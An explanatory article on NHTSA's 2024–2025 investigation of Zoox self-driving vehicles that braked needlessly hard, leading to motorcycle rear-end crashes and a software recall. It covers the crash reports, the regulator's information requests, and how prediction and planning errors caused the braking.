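# The NHTSA investigation of unexpected hard braking by Zoox vehicles, 2024–2025

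## The two crashes and how they reached the regulator

In April 2024, four days apart, two Toyota Highlanders driving themselves on Zoox software braked hard without need, and each time a motorcycle ran into the back of the car. Both cars were moving slowly and, by Zoox's account, nobody needed medical treatment. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened investigation PE24015 on 10 May 2024. The case centred on the braking and on whether software that brakes without good reason is legally defective. NHTSA closed it on 31 March 2025, and its *PE24015 Close Resume* (2025) reports that Zoox had recalled its software on 258 vehicles.

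Zoox, which Amazon owns, had two kinds of vehicle on the road in 2024. The first was a test fleet of Toyota Highlander Hybrids that Zoox had retrofitted with its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that do all the driving within set conditions. Each of the two Highlanders that crashed carried a safety driver who could take over from the system. According to Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025), the Highlanders meet all applicable federal safety standards.

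The other vehicle was the robotaxi, which was not involved in either April crash. Zoox designed it from scratch to carry passengers without a driver. It has no steering wheel or pedals and can travel in either direction. In 2022, Zoox certified that the robotaxi met the federal standards instead of taking the usual course of requesting an exemption, and NHTSA spent more than two years examining that decision in a separate inquiry. NHTSA's *AQ23001 Close Resume* (2025) puts the number of robotaxis at 64 and records that Zoox received an exemption in August 2025.

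### What NHTSA can do about a defect

NHTSA writes safety standards, but it can also act against a dangerous vehicle that breaks none of them. Its Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) handles these cases. ODI had a little over 90 staff when NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) described its methods. The office reviews drivers' complaints, manufacturers' reports and other information, and considers both how severe a hazard is and how often it occurs. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints but conducted only 88 formal investigations.

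A formal case normally begins with a preliminary evaluation, the "PE" in PE24015. The investigator publishes an opening résumé, sends the manufacturer written questions and analyzes the answers. If ODI then wants more tests or data, it moves the case up to an engineering analysis, in which it may also question rival manufacturers or bring in an outside laboratory. When the evidence points to a safety defect and the company has not recalled the product, NHTSA can ask for a recall in writing and, failing that, order one. It seldom has to, because most companies file a recall themselves during the investigation, which NHTSA calls an "influenced recall". NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for a preliminary evaluation and 18 for an engineering analysis. The Zoox case took almost eleven months and never went past the preliminary stage.

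The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act leaves much of the meaning of "safety defect" open. At 49 U.S.C. 30102, it defines a defect, rather circularly, as including "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". To require a recall, the defect must also relate to motor vehicle safety, which means it must pose an "unreasonable risk of accidents occurring because of the design, construction, or performance" of the vehicle, or an unreasonable risk of death or injury if an accident happens.

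In a nonbinding enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained how it reads those words for automated vehicles. Software and its later updates count as motor vehicle equipment, so a fault in code can be a defect. For an ordinary part, NHTSA looks for a "significant number of failures", which courts have taken to mean more than a trivial number. If engineers already know the root cause of a software hazard, NHTSA considers a defect to exist even if nothing has yet gone wrong on the road.

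To decide whether a defect poses an unreasonable risk, NHTSA asks whether it is likely to cause a "non-negligible" number of crashes, injuries or deaths in the future. If the hazard is serious enough, a very small number is sufficient. A company whose software has braked wrongly twice, and which knows why, therefore has little room to argue that two incidents are too few to establish a defect, though it can still argue that the risk is reasonable.

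### The order that made Zoox report

NHTSA learned of both crashes from Zoox, which was required to report them. Since 2021, a Standing General Order has obliged companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems (ADS). The version in force in April 2024, NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), applies when the ADS was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash was over. It applies equally to prototypes with a safety driver and finished driverless cars. Any impact with another road user or with property counts as a crash if it causes damage or injury, however slight. A company that reports late or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $26,315 per violation per day.

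The order sets its shortest reporting deadline for crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital or a vulnerable road user, which it defines as anyone who is not in a motor vehicle with more than three wheels. This includes motorcyclists as well as pedestrians and cyclists. NHTSA loosened the rules a year later in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), issued on 24 April 2025 and effective from 16 June. For vehicles with an ADS, the two versions compare as follows.

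| Type of crash | Rule in April 2024 | Rule since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, or a person taken to hospital | Report within one day, update on the tenth day | Report within five days |
| Vulnerable road user | Report within one day, update on the tenth day, if the person was hurt, was struck, was on or in a damaged vehicle, or allegedly helped cause the crash | Report within five days, if a vehicle struck the person |
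| Tow-away or air bag | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Any other crash | Report by the 15th of the next month | Same date, but only if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or the ADS vehicle crashed alone or struck something |

The 2025 version also dropped some routine paperwork. Among other changes listed in a May 2026 NHTSA notice, companies no longer have to file scheduled updates when they have nothing new to add, or monthly reports when they have had no crashes.

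Because the other party in each crash was on a motorcycle, each report was due the next day. If a car had bumped the Highlanders and done the same light damage, Zoox could have waited until 15 May to report, five days after NHTSA opened its investigation.

Zoox might not have had to report either crash under the 2025 wording. In both crashes the motorcycle struck the car, so on a literal reading no vehicle struck a vulnerable road user. If the damage also came to less than $1,000, neither crash would meet any of the conditions. NHTSA may well read "strike" more broadly, since both riders ended up on the ground.

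### Spring Valley, 24 April

The public account of both crashes comes from Zoox. NHTSA publishes companies' reports as data files, without street names and with only the month of each crash. In its guide to the data, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), NHTSA warns that the reports may be incomplete or unverified. The exact dates come from a chronology that Zoox filed with its recall in March 2025. Nobody called the police to either crash, so there is no police account to compare with Zoox's.

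The first crash happened at 16:54 on a clear afternoon in Spring Valley, just outside Las Vegas. *Report 30610-7578*, a copy of the NHTSA data on the tracker site Platform Aeronaut, contains Zoox's narrative. The Zoox vehicle, a 2019 Highlander, was heading west in autonomous mode and turning right at low speed. It braked, and then the safety driver disengaged the system. While the car was slowing, a motorcyclist accelerated, apparently to overtake, and hit the rear bumper and quarter panel on the driver's side. The motorcycle and rider fell.

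The motorcycle was scraped, and the Highlander's rear bumper and trim had minor damage. The two parties exchanged details, and the motorcyclist reported no injury and rode away. The Zoox operator later reported pain and tightness in the lower back.

This narrative doesn't explain why the car braked. Zoox first mentioned a bicyclist alongside the car in its 2025 chronology, which said the software "braked unnecessarily hard" for the bicyclist. The 2024 report, including its ten-day update, doesn't mention a bicyclist, so someone who read only that report would mainly notice the motorcyclist's impatience.

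### San Francisco, 28 April

The second crash happened at 12:51 on a Sunday. According to Zoox's narrative in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7589*, another 2019 Highlander was waiting at a red light in the right lane of a southbound street. When the light turned green, it entered the intersection and began to bear right. A motorcyclist who was lane-splitting (riding between lines of traffic) came around other vehicles and quickly approached the Highlander from behind, crossing from the left side of its lane to the right. The Highlander braked and the operator disengaged. The motorcycle then struck the rear bumper and quarter panel, this time on the passenger's side, and again both the motorcycle and its rider fell.

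This crash damaged only the motorcycle's fairing, left mirror and left turn signal lenses. The rider appeared to have scraped his hands, but he declined medical attention and left without giving his details. Zoox wrote in the 2025 chronology that its software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision" and again braked harder than it needed to.

The data list a speed of 2 mph for the Spring Valley crash and 7 mph for the San Francisco crash. NHTSA labels this field "precrash speed" but defines it as the speed of the subject vehicle, here the Highlander, "at the time of the incident", so neither figure can safely be read as the speed at impact or the speed when braking began. A car that has just braked hard may have been going much faster a second earlier. Neither report gives the motorcycles' speeds, which would matter at least as much to how hard the riders fell.

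The reports also leave unclear how much the operators added to the braking when they disengaged the ADS. In both narratives, the car braked, the operator took over, and then the motorcycle hit, so the ADS may not have been in control at impact. The order still covers both crashes because its window is 30 seconds. Zoox later attributed the unnecessary braking to the software, which establishes that it started there, but neither narrative includes how hard the car braked or whether the operator kept braking, eased off or steered after taking over.

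### Who was hurt

Zoox reported one injured motorcyclist, the man in San Francisco with scraped hands. The person hurt in Nevada was Zoox's own operator. News accounts, however, have tended to describe two injured motorcyclists. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Probes Amazon-Owned Zoox Self-Driving Vehicles After Crashes* (2024) reported minor injuries to motorcyclists in both crashes, and in April 2025 Varghese also wrote in a Reuters story, *NHTSA closes probe into 258 Zoox vehicles*, that the collisions had injured motorcyclists.

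The mistake probably comes from the wording of NHTSA's *PE24015 Open Resume* (2024). It states that a motorcyclist collided with a Zoox vehicle in each incident, and in the next sentence that each incident "resulted in minor injuries", without saying who was injured. The crash data can be misread in the same way, because both reports list the severity as "Minor". That category covers possible injuries to anyone involved, including an operator's sore back, as long as they did not require medical treatment.

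The correction is also limited, because Zoox knew only what the riders told its staff or what the staff could see. One rider left without exchanging details. The Nevada motorcyclist reported no injury but could still have had one.

### NHTSA opens the case

Zoox filed its first report on 25 April and its second on 29 April, each on time and one day after the crash. According to its chronology, Zoox also put in place an "interim containment action" on those two days. This is its term for a temporary measure that reduces a risk until new software is ready. Zoox also offered to talk with NHTSA, and they spoke on 26 April and 1 May. NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation on 10 May.

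ODI opened the case based only on the two crash reports. The opening résumé lists no public complaints or other incidents, and it gives the reason for the case as "SGO Review", a review of reports filed under the general order. By then ODI had confirmed that both cars were in autonomous mode leading up to the collisions. Both crashes occurred in daylight and within the system's operational design domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed to drive in.

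The crashes caused two minor injuries. On the sample risk matrix that NHTSA published in 2020, a hazard that leads only to minor injury is rated green, the lowest of three risk ratings, at every frequency except the highest. However, ODI keeps separate matrices for particular hazards, and the résumé gives no score for this one. ODI may still have opened the case because a car that brakes hard for no reason at 40 mph could cause far more harm than one that does so in a slow turn, and because two such crashes in four days did not show how often the braking itself occurred.

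NHTSA's investigation covered more than the two crashes. It would examine how the ADS had performed in them, how the system behaved in crosswalks around vulnerable road users, and how it performed in other similar rear-end collisions, of which ODI later counted two more. Neither crash narrative mentions a crosswalk, and NHTSA gave no reason for including crosswalks. The résumé lists both the "Zoox automated vehicle" and the driving system as its subject, with no restriction to the Highlanders. Before sending Zoox any formal questions, NHTSA estimated the number of vehicles at 500, almost twice the 258 that the company eventually recalled.

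## What NHTSA asked Zoox and what the data showed

NHTSA sent Zoox its formal questions on 30 May 2024, twenty days after opening the case. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024) contains 13 numbered requests, several with a dozen parts. By then ODI had noticed that in both April crashes, the Highlander had braked for a road user who was not in front of it. ODI considered this especially dangerous for people behind the car, who cannot reasonably anticipate the braking. Someone following a car can usually see why it might stop, such as a red light or a pedestrian stepping out, but nothing on the road ahead warns them that it will brake for a cyclist beside its rear door.

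### The definition of a "subject incident"

To find out whether there had been other crashes of this kind, ODI defined a "subject incident" that Zoox could search for in its records. In a subject incident, the ADS slows the car rapidly on a public road in response to another road user whose leading edge is not ahead of the car's own when the braking starts, and contact with a road user follows. NHTSA did not define "leading edge", but it most naturally means the foremost point, such as a car's front bumper or a bicycle's front wheel.

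The definition uses the other road user's position rather than whether the braking was necessary. Otherwise, Zoox would have had to decide which of its own stops were justified, which was the point in dispute. Position is easier to establish from sensor data, and it is a reasonable substitute because a car seldom avoids a crash by braking hard for someone beside or behind it. An overtaking car that is about to cut in is one exception, and the definition would include a justified stop of that kind if contact followed.

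If the ADS brakes hard for a cyclist riding alongside, whose front wheel is level with the car's rear door, and a motorcycle then hits the car from behind, the crash is a subject incident, even though the car wasn't braking for the motorcyclist. This is roughly what happened in Spring Valley. The same crash does not qualify if the cyclist's front wheel is a foot ahead of the car's bumper when the braking starts.

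A motorcycle approaching from behind meets the definition if the ADS brakes because of the motorcycle, but not if the car brakes for a red light and the rider fails to stop. NHTSA understood the San Francisco crash as the first case.

NHTSA's information request did not require Zoox to list a crash if the pedestrian was in front of the car, even if the pedestrian was standing on the curb with no intention of crossing and the car stopped for no good reason and was hit from behind. This is a large omission, because software can misjudge people ahead of the car as well as people beside it. It also fits poorly with the investigation's stated scope, since NHTSA's opening résumé included the system's behavior in crosswalks, where pedestrians are usually ahead of the car. The information request never mentions crosswalks.

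Two earlier Zoox crashes in San Francisco fall outside the definition for different reasons. In April 2023, an e-scooter ran into a Highlander that was stopping for traffic ahead, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-5232*. Leaving this crash out makes sense because any human driver would also have stopped. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-7292* describes a crash in February 2024, when a Highlander braked partway through a right turn because of an unexpected system fault and a passenger car hit it from behind. This case is harder because the car's driver had no more warning than the motorcyclists did. It still falls outside the definition, since the Highlander was reacting to its own fault and not to a road user.

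The definition also excludes every case without a collision. The same software error on an empty street would not be a subject incident, so ODI needed a broader count too.

### The thirteen requests

NHTSA's requests can be grouped by what they were for.

| Purpose | Requests | What NHTSA asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1, part of 2, and 9 | Number of vehicles and where they ran; miles driven by the ADS; changes to the operational design domain |
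| Frequency | Part of 2 | Braking events above 0.4 g; subject incidents |
| Reconstruction | 3 to 6 | Data, description, timeline, video and logs for each subject incident |
| Design | 8, 11 and 12 | Software changes; braking limits; response to being overtaken; labels on the vehicle |
| Zoox's own assessment | 7, 10 and 13 | Tests and analyses, including drafts; safety procedures; Zoox's view of the causes |

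The broader count covered every time the ADS commanded braking that peaked above 0.4 g, from 1 June 2021 to 31 May 2024. At 0.4 g (3.924 m/s²), a car loses almost 9 mph every second and stops from 30 mph in about three and a half seconds and 75 feet. This is firm braking, but well short of the hardest stop a car can make on dry asphalt. Because NHTSA asked about the peak, a brief jab at the brakes would count as well as a full stop. Braking needed to avoid hitting a pedestrian would also count, so someone still has to examine each event to decide whether the braking was necessary.

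A count of hard-braking events means little without the distance driven, so NHTSA asked Zoox for its mileage over the same 36 months as the events. Dividing events by miles gives a rate, which investigators can compare between months to see whether new software helped. Growth in mileage alone can greatly increase a count. IIHS, a US road-safety institute funded by insurers, cites figures from Waymo, another robotaxi company, whose vehicles drove 70,000 miles in San Francisco in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. If they had braked hard equally often per mile in both years, the count would have risen more than 190-fold.

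NHTSA wanted both figures broken down by geographical area, because vehicles have more reasons to brake per mile in a crowded city center than on a quiet suburban road. It also wanted them split by whether a human supervisor and passengers were on board. A safety driver who takes over early may cut short a braking event that the ADS would have continued. A company may also keep its driverless cars on easier routes, in which case a lower rate of hard braking without a supervisor would be partly due to the routes.

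NHTSA asked for much more detail about subject incidents, but over a shorter period, from 1 January 2023 to 31 May 2024. Zoox had to give the car's speed when braking began and its peak deceleration, neither of which is in the public reports of the April crashes. It also had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before each incident, listing every use of the brakes by the system or a human operator. The timeline would show how much the safety drivers added to the braking in April.

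The sixth request was probably the most revealing. NHTSA asked for the path the ADS had predicted for every road user who influenced the decision to brake, along with the path that road user actually took. It also asked how confident the system had been in its predictions. An engineer can use this information to distinguish faults that look identical from outside the car. The system may have assigned a high probability to a collision that was never going to happen, which is a fault in prediction, or it may have assigned a low probability and braked hard anyway, which points to the part of the software that decides how to respond. Zoox also had to explain how it had searched its records for incidents, since a poor search would make the problem look rarer than it was.

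The design requests covered past software changes related to the incidents and any that Zoox expected to make within 120 days of its answer. NHTSA also asked how hard the ADS could brake compared with the vehicle itself, and how it was designed to respond when another road user approached or overtook. Another question was about exterior labels, which might lead riders to leave more room by telling them that the car is driving itself.

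NHTSA also asked Zoox what it thought had caused the incidents and how the braking had avoided collisions or made them less severe. It requested Zoox's internal analyses, including unfinished drafts, so that it could compare the company's explanation with what its engineers had written.

### The deadline and Zoox's answer

Zoox had until 12 July 2024 to respond. It could ask for an extension, but it still had to submit whatever it had by that date. A late, incomplete or inaccurate answer could cost Zoox as much as $27,168 a day in civil penalties for each violation, though the law capped the total for connected violations at $135,828,178. NHTSA could also seek a court order.

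Zoox says it answered in full on the deadline. It met with NHTSA three days later and at least five more times between late August and mid-February. In these later meetings, the two sides discussed the answers and Zoox supplied more information.

NHTSA does not appear to have published any version of the answers. Its public file includes Zoox's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), a letter of 23 September that accompanied some of the additional material. Zoox asked NHTSA to keep all of that material secret indefinitely, arguing that competitors would otherwise learn how its system perceives, predicts and plans, and how the company collects and reviews vehicle data. It cited the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information. Zoox read a 2019 Supreme Court decision to mean that this exemption protects information that a company keeps private and gives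 to the government with some assurance of secrecy.

The letter is a request rather than an NHTSA ruling, and it covers only the September material. Its argument is plausible for details of the prediction software but would be weaker for total miles, which Waymo publishes without obvious harm to its business.

### Four collisions

According to NHTSA's closing résumé, ODI reviewed the hard braking events and concluded that Zoox vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. Zoox had reported three of the four collisions under the Standing General Order, and the fourth was not reportable.

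The résumé's table of incidents lists three collisions reported under the order, all with an injury, so the unreported collision was the one without an injury. NHTSA didn't explain why the order did not apply to it. The most likely reason is that it also caused no damage, because an impact without damage or injury is not a crash under the order. If so, ODI would have learned of it only through the information request.

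None of the cases came from public complaints. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025), which is meant to list the complaints behind an investigation, has no entries. For an ordinary car model, ODI can look for a pattern in complaints from thousands of owners. But Zoox owned and operated all of these vehicles, so ODI depended heavily on the company's own records.

"Contributed to" means that the Zoox vehicle's behavior helped cause the collision, possibly along with other factors, such as a rider who was too close or going too fast. It does not assign legal fault, which insurers and courts decide under state traffic and liability law. They may well put much of the blame on the person who ran into the car ahead. NHTSA was assessing whether the software created an unreasonable risk. Software can create such a risk even if the other party is legally at fault in every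 crash.

### Report 30610-4810

Two of the three reported collisions were the April 2024 crashes that started the investigation. NHTSA's closing résumé identifies the other only as report 30610-4810, but the number indicates roughly when Zoox filed it. The first part of a report number identifies the company, and the second part seems to run in one sequence for all companies. Waymo first filed report 30270-4768 on 25 January 2023, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-4768*, and Zoox submitted report 30610-4815 on 14 February 2023, according to NHTSA's guide to the crash data. Zoox therefore probably filed report 30610-4810 between those dates, more than fourteen months before the April 2024 crashes.

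The exact crash is harder to identify. California's Department of Motor Vehicles lists Zoox collisions on 30 January and on 7, 8 and 11 February 2023 (California DMV, 2026). It could be any of these four, or a crash outside California, since Zoox also tested in Nevada.

If the dating is right, NHTSA had held the report for over a year when it opened the case, but it cited only the two April crashes. ODI may not have recognized the earlier crash as a braking problem until it had Zoox's data. This is plausible because Zoox's report on Spring Valley did not mention the cyclist the car had braked for.

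The early date also means the software may have been braking this way since at least the beginning of 2023, but the public documents don't show whether it was. In the chronology it filed with the recall, Zoox traced each of the April crashes to a separate software issue. It did not mention the other two collisions, which could have come from the same issues or from something else.

### The missing figures

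NHTSA has not published the mileage figures Zoox gave it, the number of braking events above 0.4 g, the number of subject incidents, the speeds and decelerations in each, or the timelines, videos and predicted paths. The closing résumé mentions that "certain thresholds, including rate of deceleration" were used to identify hard braking events, but it does not give the other thresholds or explain how ODI decided that a vehicle had contributed to a collision. NHTSA gave no date, place or description for the fourth collision.

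Nobody outside NHTSA and Zoox can calculate how often the vehicles braked hard, how often they did so unnecessarily, or how often that led to a collision. NHTSA warns that its crash data are not adjusted for differences such as miles driven. IIHS notes that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage, and that companies other than Waymo release little or none. The published record therefore doesn't show whether the collision rate is closer to four per million miles or four per ten million, a tenfold difference.

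## Why the software braked, according to Zoox

Zoox gave a short public account of the braking when it recalled the software in March 2025. It described two errors, one for each of the April 2024 crashes. In Spring Valley, the software overreacted to a cyclist near the car. In San Francisco, it wrongly predicted a collision as a motorcycle came up from behind. NHTSA has not published Zoox's data.

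### From detection to braking

An automated driving system decides what to do in stages. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once*, an undated article from Zoox's parent company, describes three of them: perception, prediction and planning. Perception uses cameras, radar, heat-sensing cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to find other road users, classify them and track their speed and direction. The sensors reach over a hundred meters in every direction, so the software can track a motorcycle behind the vehicle as well as a pedestrian ahead. The article is about the robotaxi, but the Highlanders carry almost the same sensors.

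For the prediction stage, the software draws the scene from above as a picture with about 60 layers and the vehicle at the center. One layer might mark pedestrians who are holding a phone, since they tend to behave differently. A neural network uses the picture to predict a set of possible paths for every moving road user, each with a probability. It might give a cyclist at the curb an 85% chance of staying there and a 15% chance of crossing. The predictions extend up to about eight seconds ahead, and the software redoes them every tenth of a second. Zoox trains the network on recorded drives, which show where each road user actually went.

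The planner then uses the forecasts to choose the vehicle's own path and speed. In a later description of its safety methods, Zoox (2026) also lists localization, which works out where the vehicle is, and control, which carries out the plan.

It also describes a collision checker, an extra layer with its own perception and algorithms that can override the planned path if it detects that the path is unsafe. An undated Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, describes a similar Collision Avoidance System, which runs in parallel with the main software and looks for near-collisions "along our intended driving path".

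Needless braking could start in several parts of the software. The perception system might get a rider's speed wrong, or the prediction system might give too much weight to an unlikely path. The planner might brake too hard for a small risk, or the collision checker might intervene when the original plan was fine.

Zoox says it evaluated the root cause of both incidents, in a statement quoted in The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025). Public accounts of the recall describe what the software did, but not which component was at fault or whether the training data contributed. According to these accounts, the software was responding to a real person in both April crashes, unlike in "phantom braking", where a car brakes for no apparent reason.

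### The cyclist at the green light

Shepardson and Sophia, who covered the recall filing for Reuters, report that the first error could occur when the Zoox vehicle had a newly green light and a bicyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. In that situation, the software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard", according to the recall report as NHTSA quotes it.

This error occurred in Spring Valley, since the bicyclist in Zoox's recall chronology was in Nevada. The crash reports alone would suggest San Francisco, because only the San Francisco report mentions a light turning green.

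Some caution made sense there. A car turning right has to cross the crosswalk on the side street, and a driver who doesn't check may hit a cyclist who is going straight and enters that crosswalk on the same green light. But NHTSA understood that the cyclist was not ahead of the Highlander's front end when the braking began. Zoox's wording amounts to a concession that the software braked too hard, but not that it should not have braked at all. The car may have needed only to slow a little and keep tracking the cyclist.

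### The motorcycle from behind

The second error was that the software might wrongly predict a collision and brake too hard when a motorcyclist or bicyclist rapidly approached the vehicle from behind. In its chronology, Zoox links this error to the San Francisco crash, which happened at 11th and Bryant streets, according to Hoodline (2024).

Although slowing down brings a vehicle behind closer, the software may have braked because it predicted that the motorcyclist would pass on the right. The Highlander was bearing right, and the motorcyclist was crossing from the left side of its lane to the right. If both had continued, the car might have turned across the rider's path, and stopping would have left room to pass. Zoox has not given this explanation itself.

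A collision followed, so calling the prediction incorrect implies that the rider would have got past if the car had kept going. That may well be true, but checking it would require the measured and predicted paths that NHTSA requested, which are not public.

### What the braking does to a rider behind

Braking can cause the collision it was meant to prevent. Suppose a car is moving at 3 m/s (about 7 mph) and a motorcycle 10 meters behind it is traveling at 8 m/s (about 18 mph). These figures are invented, not taken from either crash.

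If the car holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 5 meters every second and the rider reaches the car in 2.0 seconds. If the car instead brakes at 0.4 g, the level NHTSA used for its count, it stops within 0.8 seconds, after rolling a little over a meter. The rider, moving at 8 m/s, covers the 11.1 meters or so to the stopped car about 1.4 seconds after the braking starts. Both calculations assume that the rider neither brakes nor steers.

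The last row of the table instead shows how hard the motorcycle must brake to avoid contact if the rider takes one second to react.

| | Car holds 3 m/s | Car brakes at 0.4 g |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the rider reaches the car | 2.0 s | About 1.4 s |
| Closing speed at contact | 5 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Braking the rider needs after a one-second reaction | About 0.25 g | Just over 1 g |

The first figure in that row is ordinary braking, but the second is as hard as most riders could brake on a dry road, or harder, so the rider would have to swerve or hit the car. An impact at 8 m/s also has about two and a half times the energy of one at 5 m/s.

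Even a brief false alarm can matter. If the software updated its forecast every tenth of a second and dropped the alarm after three updates, the car would already have slowed from 3 m/s to about 1.8 m/s.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Zoox could have prevented both errors by making the software slower to brake, but the software would then have missed more real hazards. Zoox (2025) describes one such hazard in a collision report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. On 4 April 2025, again at 11th and Bryant, an empty Zoox vehicle was waiting at a red light with an e-bike rider in the bike lane to its right. The cyclist set off straight ahead before the light changed. The Zoox vehicle followed on green, and when it was nearly through the intersection, the cyclist abruptly veered left into its path. Software tuned to ignore cyclists beside the vehicle at a green light would handle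 this situation badly.

A standard piece of decision theory puts the trade-off into numbers. It is an illustration, not Zoox's published algorithm. Let *p* be the probability that the car will hit someone unless it brakes, *M* the cost of missing that hazard, and *F* the cost of braking for nothing. If the car doesn't brake, the expected cost is *pM*. If it does, and braking always prevents the collision, the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F*. Braking is the better choice when *pM* is larger than (1 − *p*)*F*, which is the same as

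*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

Suppose *M* is 100. On an empty road, needless braking causes little more than a jolt, so *F* might be 5, and the car should brake once the probability passes about 5%. With a motorcycle close behind, needless braking could make the rider fall. If that raises *F* to 40, the threshold rises to about 29%. A 15% chance that a cyclist will cross would justify braking in the first case but not in the second.

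The formula changes when the danger comes from behind, because braking may not prevent the collision. If braking removes only a fraction *e* of the expected harm, the threshold becomes *F* / (*eM* + *F*). With *M* at 100, *F* at 40 and *e* at one tenth, the car should brake only if it estimates the chance of a collision at more than 80%. If braking would not reduce the harm, the car should not brake, however likely the collision is.

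The first error Zoox describes, an over-cautious reaction, sounds more like giving too little weight to the people behind the vehicle, while the second, an incorrectly anticipated collision, sounds more like overestimating its probability. This interpretation rests on two short phrases, and Zoox may not have worded the recall report with this distinction in mind.

A real planner also has more than two options. It can ease off the accelerator, brake gently or steer, and a slight, early slowdown gives a rider behind time to respond. To choose well, the planner must predict how other people will react to each option. Amazon Science describes Zoox engineers working on this capability, but does not say when the Highlanders received it. A planner without it would treat the motorcyclist's path as fixed, even though the car's own braking makes that path dangerous.

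The same difficulty affects testing. Zoox's 2026 safety framework estimates how many miles its vehicles will drive per collision, injury and death. It counts harm to anyone involved, including motorcyclists, so in principle it covers rear-end crashes caused by needless braking. One of Zoox's methods is to replay recorded drives through new software. But a motorcyclist in a recording was reacting to what the car did on that drive. If the new software brakes where the old software didn't, the simulation has to estimate what the rider would have done, and the framework doesn't explain how Zoox handles this. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) notes that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

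### The Las Vegas crash of 8 April 2025

Eight days after NHTSA closed the braking case, a Zoox robotaxi crashed after making a different kind of wrong prediction. The empty robotaxi was driving east in Las Vegas when a passenger car began what looked like a left turn across the robotaxi's lanes. According to Zoox's account in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-10473* (2025), the robotaxi predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind the car. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but could not avoid hitting it.

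The resulting recall, 25E029, covered 270 vehicles. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025), the formal defect notice to NHTSA, says that the fault arises when the robotaxi is traveling above 40 mph and another vehicle edges out of a driveway toward its lane, then stops. The software may make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the other vehicle will continue, and plan a path that depends on it. By the time the prediction proves wrong, the robotaxi can no longer avoid a collision. Speed matters because braking distance grows with its square. A vehicle braking from 45 mph needs more than three times the distance it needs from 25 mph.

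This explanation is much clearer than the public one for the 2024 crashes. Zoox attributed the problem to misplaced confidence in the software's predictions. A forecast that gives one path a 95% probability should be wrong about one time in twenty, and a planner can allow for that. If the forecast is wrong far more often, the planner will leave too little room for the other possibilities. In Las Vegas, the software needed to allow for the possibility that the car would stop, and to do so early enough to brake.

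The two recalls therefore describe nearly opposite failures. In April 2024 the vehicles braked hard for collisions that, by Zoox's account, were not going to happen. In April 2025 the robotaxi relied on another driver to clear its path and braked hard too late. Making the software generally more or less cautious would tend to fix one problem but worsen the other, whereas better predictions would help with both.

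Zoox updated the Highlanders on 30 July 2024, and the software in the second recall ran on public roads from 1 August. The filing doesn't link the second fault to the first fix, and a new release usually contains many changes, so the dates alone don't show that the fix caused the fault.

Zoox's accounts of the Las Vegas crash also differ. *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025) quotes a company statement that the passenger car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, while the recall report describes vehicles that encroach "incrementally" and "creep forward". Zoox reported no injuries in both, but updated its crash report in June 2025 to add the other driver's claim of neck, back and wrist pain.

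That report lists the robotaxi's speed as 11 mph, although Zoox traced the fault to speeds above 40 mph, so the figure was probably recorded after most of the braking. The same may be true of the 2 and 7 mph listed for the Highlanders in the 2024 crashes.

### Whether the riders' conduct excuses the software

Zoox puts some of the responsibility on the motorcyclists in its accounts. One accelerated to overtake a turning car, and the other came up quickly between lines of traffic. Both crashes might have been avoided if the riders had left more room to stop.

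The two riders were subject to different laws on lane-splitting. California allows it, as defined in section 21658.1 of its Vehicle Code, but a rider still has to pass safely and at a reasonable speed. Under section 486.351 of the Nevada Revised Statutes, a motorcyclist may not ride between lanes of vehicles or overtake another vehicle within the same lane. Zoox's report doesn't say whether the Spring Valley rider was in the Highlander's lane, so it is unclear whether the rider broke that rule.

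Both maneuvers are foreseeable, whether or not they are legal. In May 2024, a lane-splitting motorcyclist in San Francisco touched the rear corner of a Waymo car that was stopped in traffic, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-7639* (2024). No braking software could have prevented that contact, but it shows how little space these riders leave. A company that tests in San Francisco has to expect them.

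The rider's conduct sometimes explains most of a crash. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-8290* describes one in Spring Valley in August 2024, when a Zoox Highlander was slowing gradually for a red light. A motorcyclist traveling at high speed two lanes over clipped an SUV and was thrown off course to the right. Nothing in Zoox's account suggests that different braking by the Highlander would have helped.

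The April crashes are different because Zoox itself says that the cars braked harder than necessary. In San Francisco, the rider's fast approach also triggered the error. The software was most likely to brake needlessly when someone was closing in from behind, which is when needless braking does the most harm. The rider's speed is therefore a poor defense of the software, which needed to handle fast-approaching traffic. Zoox has a somewhat better argument in the Spring Valley crash, because the car was braking for the cyclist and the motorcycle merely happened to be behind it. Even so, traffic behind a turning car is normal, and braking hard without need puts whoever is following at risk.

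## The recall, the closing of the case and whether the fix worked

When Zoox recalled its braking software in March 2025, none of its vehicles were still running it. The chronology Zoox filed with the recall and NHTSA's closing résumé give the order of events.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 and 29 April 2024 | Zoox starts interim containment, one day after each crash |
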